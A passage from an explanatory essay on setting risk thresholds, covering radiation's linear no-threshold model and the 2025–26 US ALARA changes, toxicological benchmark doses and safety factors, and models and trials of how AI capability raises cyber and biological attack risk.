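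Nair and colleagues (2009) followed nearly 70,000 residents of the coast of Kerala, India, where radioactive thorium in the sand makes natural radiation unusually high. Cancer did not increase with dose. The estimated risk fell by 13% per gray, with a 95% confidence interval from a 58% fall to a 46% rise. Critics of the linear model often cite this result, but the interval includes both a substantial benefit and a risk nearly as high as the 52% per gray in INWORKS. The study is evidence against a much higher risk than other studies suggest, but it is hardly any evidence for a threshold.

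No study can prove that the line continues to zero, because some doses will always be too small to test. Researchers can only show that any threshold must be below a certain dose. According to the NRC, a 2020 review concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. That estimate is uncertain, but if it is correct, the US worker limit is at least five times any safe level. The public limit of 1 mSv could still be below a threshold, particularly if the body recovers from each year's dose.

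### The cost of fear

Critics also blame the linear model for harm caused by fear of radiation. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Trichopoulos and colleagues estimated that women in Greece ended about 2,500 wanted pregnancies because they feared radiation, although doses there were at most about 1 mSv. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, officials in the prefecture attributed more than 2,000 deaths, many among old people, to the evacuation and its aftermath. The earthquake and tsunami contributed to some of those deaths. The United Nations committee on radiation effects has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation.

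Most of these decisions did not follow from the linear model. The Japanese government evacuated areas where people might receive 20 mSv in a year, a dose that carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of fatal cancer under the model. The risk is far lower for an 85-year-old hospital patient, who is unlikely to live long enough to develop the cancer, and moving a frail person can easily be more dangerous. Fear comes from taking "no safe dose" to mean that every dose is dangerous. The same error appears in predictions that multiply a tiny dose by a huge population. Under the model, a flight across the United States carries a risk of about 1 in 570,000, so 100 million such flights would cause 175 deaths. That figure sounds precise, but no direct evidence supports it. In 2007 the ICRP advised against using its risk estimates this way.

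Deaths from needless evacuation are a reason to compare the risk of radiation with the risk of avoiding it, but they are not evidence about whether small doses cause cancer.

### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. He wanted to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. According to the order, the two standards lack a "sound scientific basis" and lead to irrational results, such as requiring nuclear plants to protect people from doses below natural levels. Natural radiation is useful for comparing the size of doses, but its presence does not make an additional dose harmless. If the additivity argument is correct, the new dose adds to the existing risk.

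The order did not require the Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and many of its contractors, to change its rules, but the department acted first. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported that the department had overhauled its nuclear safety directives and shared them with companies before making them public. On 9 January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialled a memo on ending ALARA. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the memo described the change as urgent for companies in the department's pilot programmes.

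A week later, a spokesperson said that ALARA standards "have not been removed or modified", according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order* (2026). This may be partly because the memo set a goal that the department had not yet carried out. *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections*, by NukeWatch, which opposes the change, shows that the main rule for workers was to change only after a formal rulemaking. But Zhang reports that the department had begun removing ALARA from other rules the previous autumn, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. By March the department had published the new orders. It said they did not loosen safety rules and that it was still evaluating what changes were needed.

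After a public process, the NRC reached a different conclusion about the science. In its July 2026 proposal, it found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no alternative model ready for use. It therefore kept the linear model as the basis for its rules and rejected fixed limits that would treat every lower dose as safe. It also kept the existing dose limits, although it would allow higher ones in particular cases. In 2021, the NRC had already rejected three petitions that relied on hormesis, including a request to raise the public limit to 100 mSv a year.

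The proposal would nevertheless remove ALARA from the regulations. The NRC argues that "reasonably achievable" has come to mean "possible" in practice, because inspectors and companies have no clear point at which to stop. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas much the same: "The 'reasonable' part got lost." The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which duties begin at set doses.

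| Annual dose (mSv) | What the proposal would require |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 1 | Radiation training |
| Worker, above 5 | Monitoring of the individual's dose |
| Worker, near 50 | Stricter measures to keep the dose within the limit |
| Public, below 0.25 | No further reduction |
| Public, 0.25 to 1 | Reduction unless the cost outweighs the benefit |

Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the duties for workers at 1 and 5 mSv already exist. Companies could decline further protection if it cost too much, and the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price. A person-rem is 10 mSv received by one person, or the same total spread over several. At α = 0.05, avoiding one death means reducing exposure by 2,000 person-rem, so the price is about $10.4 million per death, or $13 million for workers. Both figures are within the range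 of $1.5 million to $25 million per death for the 1978 benzene rule. The NRC says that companies' own spending benchmarks are generally much higher than its official value.

A price of this kind is a sensible way to define "reasonable", and the NRC could have added it without abolishing ALARA. It considered clarifying the old rule but thought people would keep their old habits. The cut-off of 0.25 mSv for the public is harder to defend. Someone who received that much every year for 70 years would have an added risk of about 1 in 1,100, and under the proposal nobody would have to ask whether a cheap measure could reduce it. Pappas notes that the current objective for radioactive wastewater from nuclear plants is 0.03 mSv a year. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told her he was not sure public doses would stay low without regulatory pressure.

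The expected savings are small. The NRC estimates about $9.5 million a year for industry and another $1 million for regulators, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. At the dollar value the NRC assigns to avoided radiation, about one additional cancer death a year would offset the savings. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the NRC does not expect that increase, because existing safety programmes would already comply and companies could keep them. But companies would save money only if they did less than they do now. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical basis for the change, and its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, has criticised the NRC for not publishing the usual document setting out the evidence behind it.

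AI developers who wanted to keep reducing risk below their capability thresholds would also need a stopping point. Without a price for a given reduction in risk, "reasonable" can drift towards whatever is possible, as the NRC says happened with radiation, or towards whatever is cheap if the company is the only judge. Radiation regulators can calculate a price because they have an estimate of α, though an uncertain one. AI developers have no comparable estimate of the harm an increase in capability would cause.

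The public comment period on the NRC's proposal closed on 31 August 2026. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

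## Calculating a limit from data: no-effect levels, benchmark doses and safety factors

Radiation regulators assume that any dose may cause cancer, and then decide how much risk to accept. For most chemical harms besides cancer, toxicologists presume a safe dose exists and try to set the limit below it. They usually aim for an "acceptable daily intake", which Barnes and Dourson (1988) define as the amount a person can take in every day, usually for a lifetime, without harm. To calculate it, they typically find a dose that did not seem to hurt laboratory animals and divide it by a safety factor, often 100, to allow for what the experiment could not show.

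The *no-effect level* is the highest dose in a study at which researchers saw no significant harm. It depends on how many animals the researchers used as well as on the chemical.

### Why smaller studies give higher limits

Suppose two laboratories test a hypothetical food dye, pellarine, that damages rats' livers. Each laboratory gives three groups of rats different daily doses, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), and keeps a control group that gets no dye. Both use the same three doses, but one has 10 rats per group and the other has 50.

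| Daily dose (mg/kg) | True probability of liver damage | Damaged, smaller study | Damaged, larger study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0 of 10 | 2 of 50 |
| 40 | 18.1% | 2 of 10 | 9 of 50 |
| 160 | 55.1% | 6 of 10 | 28 of 50 |

Neither laboratory knows the true probabilities. Each compares its dosed rats with its control group, and calls a difference significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. In the smaller study only the highest dose has a significant effect, so the no-effect level is 40 mg/kg. In the larger study 9 damaged livers out of 50 are also significant, so the no-effect level is 10 mg/kg. Dividing by 100 gives limits of 0.4 and 0.1 mg/kg. The two laboratories saw similar rates of damage, yet people could eat four times as much dye under the limit from the smaller study.

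The smaller laboratory saw no damage at 10 mg/kg, but this is weak evidence of safety. If each rat has a probability p of liver damage, the chance that none of the 10 has damage is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 5% when p is 26%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 26%. For n animals the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so even no cases among 50 rats would allow a rate of up to about 5.8%. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) gives 31% and 7% because it uses a stricter bound. A laboratory would need about 3,000 rats with no cases to show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to any test with no positive results, including one in which an AI model fails every attempt at a task.

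According to the EPA, simulations and reanalyses of old experiments show that at doses that qualify as no-effect levels, the response is on average about 5–20% above that of the control group. In practice, the no-effect level is the dose below which an experiment cannot detect an effect.

Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, pointed out that this rule penalised companies for running large studies. Regulators had to set minimum group sizes, and many companies used exactly the minimum. Crump, who had helped to develop the additivity argument for cancer, also objected that the rule ignores how steeply harm rises with dose. And if even the lowest dose in a study does harm, the study can't provide a no-effect level. In his hypothetical example, a company's rats lose weight at every dose, so the regulator makes the company pay for a second two-year study at lower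 doses, which only confirms the curve the first had shown.

### Fitting a curve to the data

Crump proposed starting from a *benchmark dose*, the dose that would cause a chosen small increase in harm according to a fitted curve. The calculation for the larger pellarine study has five steps.

1. Choose the increase in harm, for example 10% *extra risk*. This means that the dye harms 10% of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy. If 20% of rats had liver damage without the dye, 10% extra risk would raise the rate to 28%, because a tenth of the other 80% is 8%.
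2. Fit a curve. The one-hit model treats harm as the result of a single random event that becomes more likely as the dose rises. When unexposed animals have no damage, the model is P(d) = 1 − e^(−bd), where P(d) is the probability of damage at dose d, and b is the slope, the risk added per mg/kg at low doses. The slope that best fits the larger study is 0.0050.
3. Find the dose for the chosen increase. Setting 1 − e^(−bd) equal to 0.1 gives d = 0.105/b. The dose for 10% extra risk is therefore 0.105/0.0050, or about 21 mg/kg.
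4. Allow for chance. The steepest slope reasonably compatible with the data is about 0.0065, which gives a dose of 0.105/0.0065, or about 16 mg/kg. This is the 95% lower bound on the benchmark dose.
5. Divide the lower bound by the safety factors. With a factor of 100, the limit is 0.16 mg/kg a day.

Crump called the lower bound the "benchmark dose". EPA uses the term for the best estimate, which is 21 here, but recommends starting from the lower bound when setting a limit. Applying the same steps to the smaller study reverses the order of the two limits.

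| All in mg/kg per day | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| No-effect level | 40 | 10 |
| Limit from the no-effect level | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Benchmark dose (best estimate) | 20 | 21 |
| Lower bound | 12 | 16 |
| Limit from the lower bound | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The estimated dose for 10% extra risk is about 20 mg/kg in both studies. The smaller study's estimate is less certain, so its lower bound is lower and the limit based on it is stricter. A manufacturer that wants a higher limit now has a reason to use more rats.

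The method can also be used when a study did not find a no-effect level. Researchers had found rib abnormalities in rat fetuses at every dose of the fungicide hexachlorobenzene they tested. Crump could still fit curves to their data, and most of the curves gave a lower bound of about 17 mg/kg on the dose that causes 10% extra risk. But if nearly all the animals are ill even at the lowest dose, the benchmark dose might be just below that dose or thousands of times lower, and EPA advises against modelling such data.

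### What the factors of 10 cover

Toxicologists usually explain the factor of 100 as 10 × 10. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than laboratory animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. Both differences can arise because the body absorbs more of a chemical or clears it more slowly, so that more of it reaches an organ such as the liver. The organ may also react more strongly to the same amount.

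A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended in 1977 that regulators divide the no-effect level by 10 when they had good long-term studies of people, by 100 when they had only good animal studies, and by 1,000 when even the animal data were scanty. EPA has also routinely applied a further factor of up to 10 when even the lowest dose tested did harm. Crump suspected that regulators chose the number 10 first and explained it afterwards. He wrote that they needed some factor that seemed prudent, and that "the fact that humans have 10 fingers undoubtedly played a role" in the choice.

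The two factors allow for differences in sensitivity, but they do not remove the 10% risk that the calculation started from. Suppose the one-hit curve for pellarine holds down to zero, and people eat the limit of 0.16 mg/kg a day. A person as sensitive as the rats would have an extra risk of about 1 in 1,200. A person 100 times as sensitive, who needs both factors of 10 in full, would have the same extra risk as a rat at 16 mg/kg, about 8%.

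Toxicologists who use a safety factor assume that the curve does not continue like this. As Crump noted, they assume that a threshold exists and that the limit is below it. They can still use the one-hit curve, which has no threshold, because they use it only to read off a dose close to the data. If they are wrong about the threshold, the calculation will not reveal the mistake.

Starting from a benchmark dose does not change this assumption. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), recommends the same safety factors whether the starting point is a benchmark dose or a no-effect level. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep limits about as strict as before, because the average effect at a no-effect level is, according to the guidance, close to 10% for harms that an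 animal either has or does not have. But both starting points are doses that probably do some harm.

### Choosing the curve

The one-hit model is one of many possible curves, and Crump tested how much the choice matters. In one of his examples, he fitted four curves to data on intestinal abnormalities in the fetuses of rats given dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning and some chemical manufacturing, during pregnancy. All four fitted the data well, and their best estimates of the dose for 10% extra risk were nearly the same, between 0.46 and 0.52 micrograms per kilogram. For an extra risk of one in a million, the estimates ranged from 0.0016 to 0.17, about a hundredfold difference.

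With only a few dozen fetuses per dose, the data could hardly distinguish between curves that diverge far below 1%. Crump therefore used the curves only near the observed range and applied a safety factor instead of extrapolating further. This makes the benchmark dose much less dependent on the choice of curve, but the safety factor that replaces the disputed extrapolation is a round number.

Curves can also differ near the data, especially in small studies. Under EPA's guidance, analysts check which curves describe the data adequately, then compare those using a score based on closeness of fit, with a penalty for complexity. Picking a single curve this way ignores the chance that another is closer to the truth. EFSA recommended averaging several curves instead in 2017, and moved to *Bayesian* averaging in 2022. In Bayesian statistics, analysts assign probabilities to the possible values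 of an unknown quantity and update them as data arrive.

In EFSA's method for harms that an animal either has or does not have, the analyst starts with eight curves and normally treats them as equally probable. The analyst then gives more weight to the curves under which the observed results were more likely. Each curve gives a range of probable values for the benchmark dose, and the analyst combines these ranges according to the weights.

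Suppose there are only two curves, and the results were three times as likely under curve A as under curve B, so A gets a weight of 75% and B gets 25%. Under A, the probability that the benchmark dose is below 14 mg/kg is 4%, and under B it is 8%. The combined probability is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 8% = 5%, so 14 mg/kg is the 95% lower bound.

One reason More and colleagues prefer this method is that the answer is easier to interpret. A conventional 95% bound describes how often such bounds would be right if researchers repeated the experiment many times. A Bayesian bound means that, given the data and the assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the benchmark dose is higher. Analysts can also build earlier studies into the starting probabilities, so each new experiment adds to what they already know.

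Using earlier studies is also risky, because the researchers may have used different animals or measured the harm differently. An analyst could also include old studies only when they move the limit in a convenient direction. For these reasons, More and colleagues want analysts to decide whether to use earlier evidence before they see the new result, and to check whether other reasonable starting probabilities would change the answer.

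*A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) reports some evidence for the change. In a small study with a poorly informative design, the conventional bounds depended heavily on how many times the data were resampled, while the Bayesian results stayed stable. In another case, starting probabilities based on several historical studies improved the estimate. Aerts also worked on EFSA's guidance, so this is not an independent test, and stable results can still be wrong. Averaging the curves helps only if at least one is roughly right, and it cannot show which is right at doses far below the data.

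EFSA did not ask for a general recalculation of old limits after changing its method. It considered recalculation least necessary where people's exposure was already less than a tenth of the limit.

### Choosing the response level

Toxicologists chose 10% as the usual response level because it is close to the smallest increase that most animal studies of cancer can detect, not because they find it acceptable to harm one person in ten. A benchmark dose therefore still depends on detection limits, but on those of a typical study rather than those of the particular study it is calculated from.

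EPA asks analysts to always report the dose for 10% extra risk, so that others can compare chemicals, but it says 10% is not a default for setting limits. It suggests a lower level for severe harms and allows a higher one for early signs that may never lead to illness. Most studies of reproduction and development can support 5%, and analysts typically use 1% for studies of people.

For pellarine, using a response level of 5% instead of 10% would roughly halve the limit, and using 1% would cut it to about a tenth, as much as adding another safety factor. But the best estimate of the dose for 1% extra risk is 2 mg/kg, and neither laboratory tested doses below 10 mg/kg. A lower response level looks more cautious, but it also makes the limit depend more on the assumed curve.

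Choosing a level is harder when the harm is a change in a measurement, such as body weight or intelligence. EPA prefers the smallest change that experts consider biologically important. If experts can't identify one, it suggests a change of one standard deviation, a measure of how much healthy individuals differ from one another. On most IQ tests that is 15 points. An average loss of 15 points would leave more than 11% of children with scores below 67, compared with 1.4% before. Few people would call this a small harm. The benchmark analysis of lead used a loss of one point instead. EPA allows a smaller change, such as half a standard deviation, for more serious effects, but that would still be 7.5 points.

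Under EFSA's stricter rule, toxicologists should not use a measurement to set a limit if nobody can justify what size of change in it is biologically relevant. This prevents them from hiding a value judgement behind a statistical convention, but it could also lead them to leave out a real harm because experts cannot agree on how much of it matters.

### The 2009 proposal for a single framework

For most cancer-causing chemicals, EPA traditionally estimated risk by extrapolating in a straight line towards zero dose, as radiation regulators do. For other harms, it applied safety factors. At a 1999 workshop, participants from government, industry and universities discussed how to bring the two methods together. Bogdanffy (2001) reports broad but not unanimous agreement that the science supported a common set of principles.

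The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) proposed a single framework for both. Its committee argued that some harms other than cancer may have no threshold in the population, while some cancers may not follow a straight line. It also objected that a limit based on safety factors draws a "bright line between possible harm and safety". Such a limit does not tell officials how many people would benefit if exposure fell from twice the limit to the limit, or from the limit to half of it. Economic analyses therefore tended to neglect harms other than cancer. The committee described three possible patterns at low doses:

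- Each person has a threshold, but the population as a whole does not, because other exposures have already brought some people to the edge of theirs.
- Both individuals and the population have a threshold, or a risk that falls to practically nothing.
- Risk rises in proportion to dose for individuals and for the population.

A population can lack a threshold even when every person in it has one. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 already have liver damage because alcohol, medicines and other chemicals have together exceeded what their livers can tolerate, and others are just below their limit. If a small daily dose of pellarine pushes 1 more person in 1,000 past their limit, twice the dose will push about 2 past it, as long as people are spread fairly evenly near the limit. This is the additivity argument again, with differences between people taking the place of chance events in cells.

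The committee wanted regulators to assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose at low doses, unless the data were good enough to reject this. It also wanted them to redefine the safe dose as the one that carries a stated risk, such as 1 in 100,000, with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The acceptable risk could be higher for a mild effect than for a severe one.

Where possible, regulators would replace fixed safety factors with estimates of how sensitivity varies. Suppose toxicologists think that people are typically 3 times as sensitive to pellarine as rats, with a 5% chance that the true ratio is above 10. Suppose they think the same about the ratio between a sensitive person and an average one. If the two ratios are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined ratio has a 5% chance of exceeding about 50 and a 1% chance of exceeding 100. The traditional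 factor of 100 would therefore be enough with 99% confidence. For another chemical it might be enough with only 80% confidence, but regulators using the traditional method would treat both chemicals the same way.

The choice of default can greatly affect the limit. For pellarine, a straight line with the steeper slope of 0.0065 gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 at about 0.0015 mg/kg. That is roughly a hundred times lower than the limit of 0.16, even before any allowance for people being more sensitive than rats. If pellarine does have a threshold, the lower limit might force manufacturers to remove a useful dye from food with no benefit to anyone's health.

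Some toxicologists thought the evidence for such a default was too weak. In *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate*, Rhomberg (2009), who worked for a consulting firm, warned that a similar suggestion from an earlier workshop "would radically alter a basic tenet of toxicology" and called for a broader examination of the science first. Bogen (2016) criticised the committee's own arguments on mathematical and biological grounds in *Linear‐No‐Threshold Default Assumptions for Noncancer and Nongenotoxic Cancer Risks*, and Crump (2016) replied in *Bogen's Critique of Linear-No-Threshold Default Assumptions*.

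Variation in people's thresholds does not by itself produce a straight-line relationship between dose and harm. If nobody is close to their threshold, at low doses the number of people harmed can fall much faster than the dose. Researchers often do not know whether a chemical adds to a process that is already making people ill, so the dispute is largely about who should bear the burden of proof, as it was with benzene.

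Regulators can state the risk at a limit without settling that dispute. They can estimate the risk even for a chemical with thresholds, if they know roughly how those thresholds vary from person to person. For harms other than cancer, EPA's 2012 guidance still described dividing the lower bound by safety factors. A limit set this way shows which dose the agency considers safe, but not how many people that dose would harm if the presumed threshold did not exist.

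## How risk rises with AI capability

AI developers have hardly any data on the worst harms, so they have to infer how risk rises with capability from how attacks work and from tests that stop well short of real harm. Toxicologists have a similar problem at doses near zero, where they disagree about the shape of the dose-response curve, but they can start from data at higher doses.

The curve also needs a scale for capability. A dose is a single number, but an AI model may be excellent at planning an experiment and poor at interpreting a photograph of one. The closest equivalent to a dose is how reliably a model, or a person using it, can do the tasks that a particular attack requires. Each kind of attack therefore has its own curve, and harm should rise with reliability as long as the attackers and defences stay the same.

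Where to set a capability threshold depends partly on how risk rises with capability. If risk stays near zero and then climbs steeply, a developer can leave weaker models alone but must act well before the climb. If risk rises gradually from the start, models below any threshold will still cause some harm.

### When every step must succeed

Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds with probability p, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the whole project succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

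| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

If a project has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 60% increases the chance of completing the project by about half a percentage point, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases that chance by about 24 points. A developer who counted only completed projects would see almost no improvement until the individual steps were fairly reliable.

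*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this many-steps model to cyberattacks and includes steps where only one of several methods has to work. For example, an attacker may get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each method has a 30% chance, at least one works 51% of the time. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. With three tries at each step, a 50% chance of success becomes 87.5%, and the ten-step project succeeds 26% of the time instead of 0.1%.

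A single hard step can keep a project's overall chance of success low. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 5%, the project succeeds less than 5% of the time, and further progress on the other nine makes almost no difference. If the tenth step takes manual skill that a chatbot cannot teach, models could improve greatly at everything else without adding much risk.

### When attackers differ in skill

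In the many-actors model, each person who might attempt a harmful project has a threshold, the amount of help they would need to succeed. Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out some attack, their skill follows a bell curve, and the attack requires skill three standard deviations above their average. About 13 of them can do it unaided. If an AI model's help adds the equivalent of a tenth of a standard deviation to their skill, the number rises to 19. At two-tenths it is 26, and at one standard deviation it is 228. The increase does not begin at any particular level of help. The National Research Council's committee described the same pattern for chemicals, where each person may have a threshold even though the population has none.

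Both models can be true at once. Suppose attackers have an average 50% chance of success at each of ten steps, but a tenth of them have a 95% chance and the rest 45%. About 60% of the skilled group would complete all ten steps, and almost no one else would. That is about 6% of all attackers, roughly sixty times the 0.1% in the table. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out such differences between attackers.

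To tell which model better describes a threat, researchers could test groups of people with different training, measuring each group's success at each step and at the whole project. They could also track real incidents. Successful attacks should appear rather suddenly if the many-steps model fits better, and increase gradually as less skilled people join in if the many-actors model does.

Cybercrime so far looks more like the many-actors model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in one month of early 2025. Later that year, investigators at Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Two cases are too few to establish how risk rises with capability,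 but they show that models were helping both low-skilled and highly skilled attackers.

The safety policies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed also refer to different attackers. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks concerns a moderately skilled person with undergraduate-level knowledge, while one criterion used by Magic, another developer, is a tenfold cut in an expert's costs. A threshold written for one group can miss how much AI helps another. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

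### Whether the additivity argument carries over

According to the additivity argument, a small addition to a process that already causes harm increases risk in proportion to the size of the addition. Cybercrime already causes a lot of harm. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. With so many attacks under way, at any given time some attackers probably need only a little help to succeed. The argument therefore applies fairly well to cybercrime, and any useful help to attackers probably adds some harm.

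For biological weapons the background is tiny. Neither model has a true threshold, since any improvement adds some risk even in the ten-step project, but the amount added depends heavily on how reliable the steps already are. When each step succeeds 50% of the time, raising every step's success rate by one percentage point adds 0.02 points to the project's overall chance of success. At 80%, the same improvement adds 1.4 points, nearly seventy times as much. The additivity argument applies only to small additions, and a new generation of AI models may add a large amount. If it does, the slope measured for this year's models could badly understate the risk from next year's.

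To raise the risk, AI must also give attackers the kind of help they lack. Better information does not help someone whose only obstacle is poor laboratory skills.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help beginners with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

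The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

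A lack of hands-on skill may explain less of the beginners' failure than many readers concluded, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which examined the participants' notebooks and chats. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with LLMs as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the manual stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implies.

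Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 chose correctly and 12 succeeded. If good advice had brought all 60 to the manual stage, and they had succeeded there at the same rate as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Bad advice was part of the obstacle in 2025, and a newer model can remove that part without anyone becoming more skilful.

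### What a null result can exclude

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and the experts and experienced forecasters had predicted much higher rates as well. The interval for the difference in the last row comes from a standard calculation on the trial's counts.

| Completed all core tasks | Without models | With models | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
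| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Forecast | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Result (95% interval) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−10 to 7) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The trial rules out a gain of 15 percentage points for people like the participants using 2025 models. The models could have more than doubled the success rate and still produced this result, so the ratio that the forecasters expected remains possible. In METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. That was reasonable given how far the result fell below the forecasts, as long as nobody concluded that uplift was zero.

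So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect moderate effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). A trial would need around 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 11,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an increase of one percentage point.

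These detection limits are much larger than the risks a developer might refuse to accept. The invented company in the earlier example could let its model raise each would-be attacker's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000. The laboratory trial could have missed an increase of 7 in 100, which is 3,500 times as large. The two figures are not directly comparable, because completing the laboratory tasks is only part of an attack. But even if only one in a thousand people who completed them could do everything else, 7 in 100 would become about 1 in 14,000, still more than three times the company's limit. A trial of this size can rule out only a large change, so it cannot show that a small risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

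It is also unclear how success in a trial translates into harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They may have expected many such outbreaks to come from accidents or from people who need no help.

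### Trials of plans and on-screen tasks

Novices gain much more from models when all the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, only ten participants answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so a large part of the result depends on very few people.

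The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a more worrying conclusion than Hong and colleagues. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but without a success rate for similar novices who had no model, this doesn't show how much the model helped.

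Developers' own trials have mostly tested plans. In 2025 Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic did not wait for a large trial, which makes sense when a mistaken precaution does much less harm than a missed danger.

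Amazon has published a far larger trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some used only internet search, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others used the model only to revise a plan they had written without it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons. They then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat test no longer showed uplift at that level.

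"No material uplift" is a weaker finding than it sounds. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. On a probability scale, a rise from 2% to 11% would not count, although it makes success more than five times as likely. The experts' lowest average rating gave the assisted biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. At that rating, the model could not have met the threshold even if the plans would have had no chance of success without it. The threshold, like the response level for a benchmark dose, reflects a choice about how much harm matters. A small absolute increase may matter a great deal when success would kill many people.

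The developer Reflection instead compared its model, Beam, with another company's model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam gave novices more help with a biological weapons plan than Kimi K3 did. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work. Even a larger trial of this design would measure only marginal risk, meaning the risk Beam adds beyond Kimi K3. It could miss most of the total uplift, as Kehoe's comparisons missed most of the harm from lead.

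### Results from simulated networks

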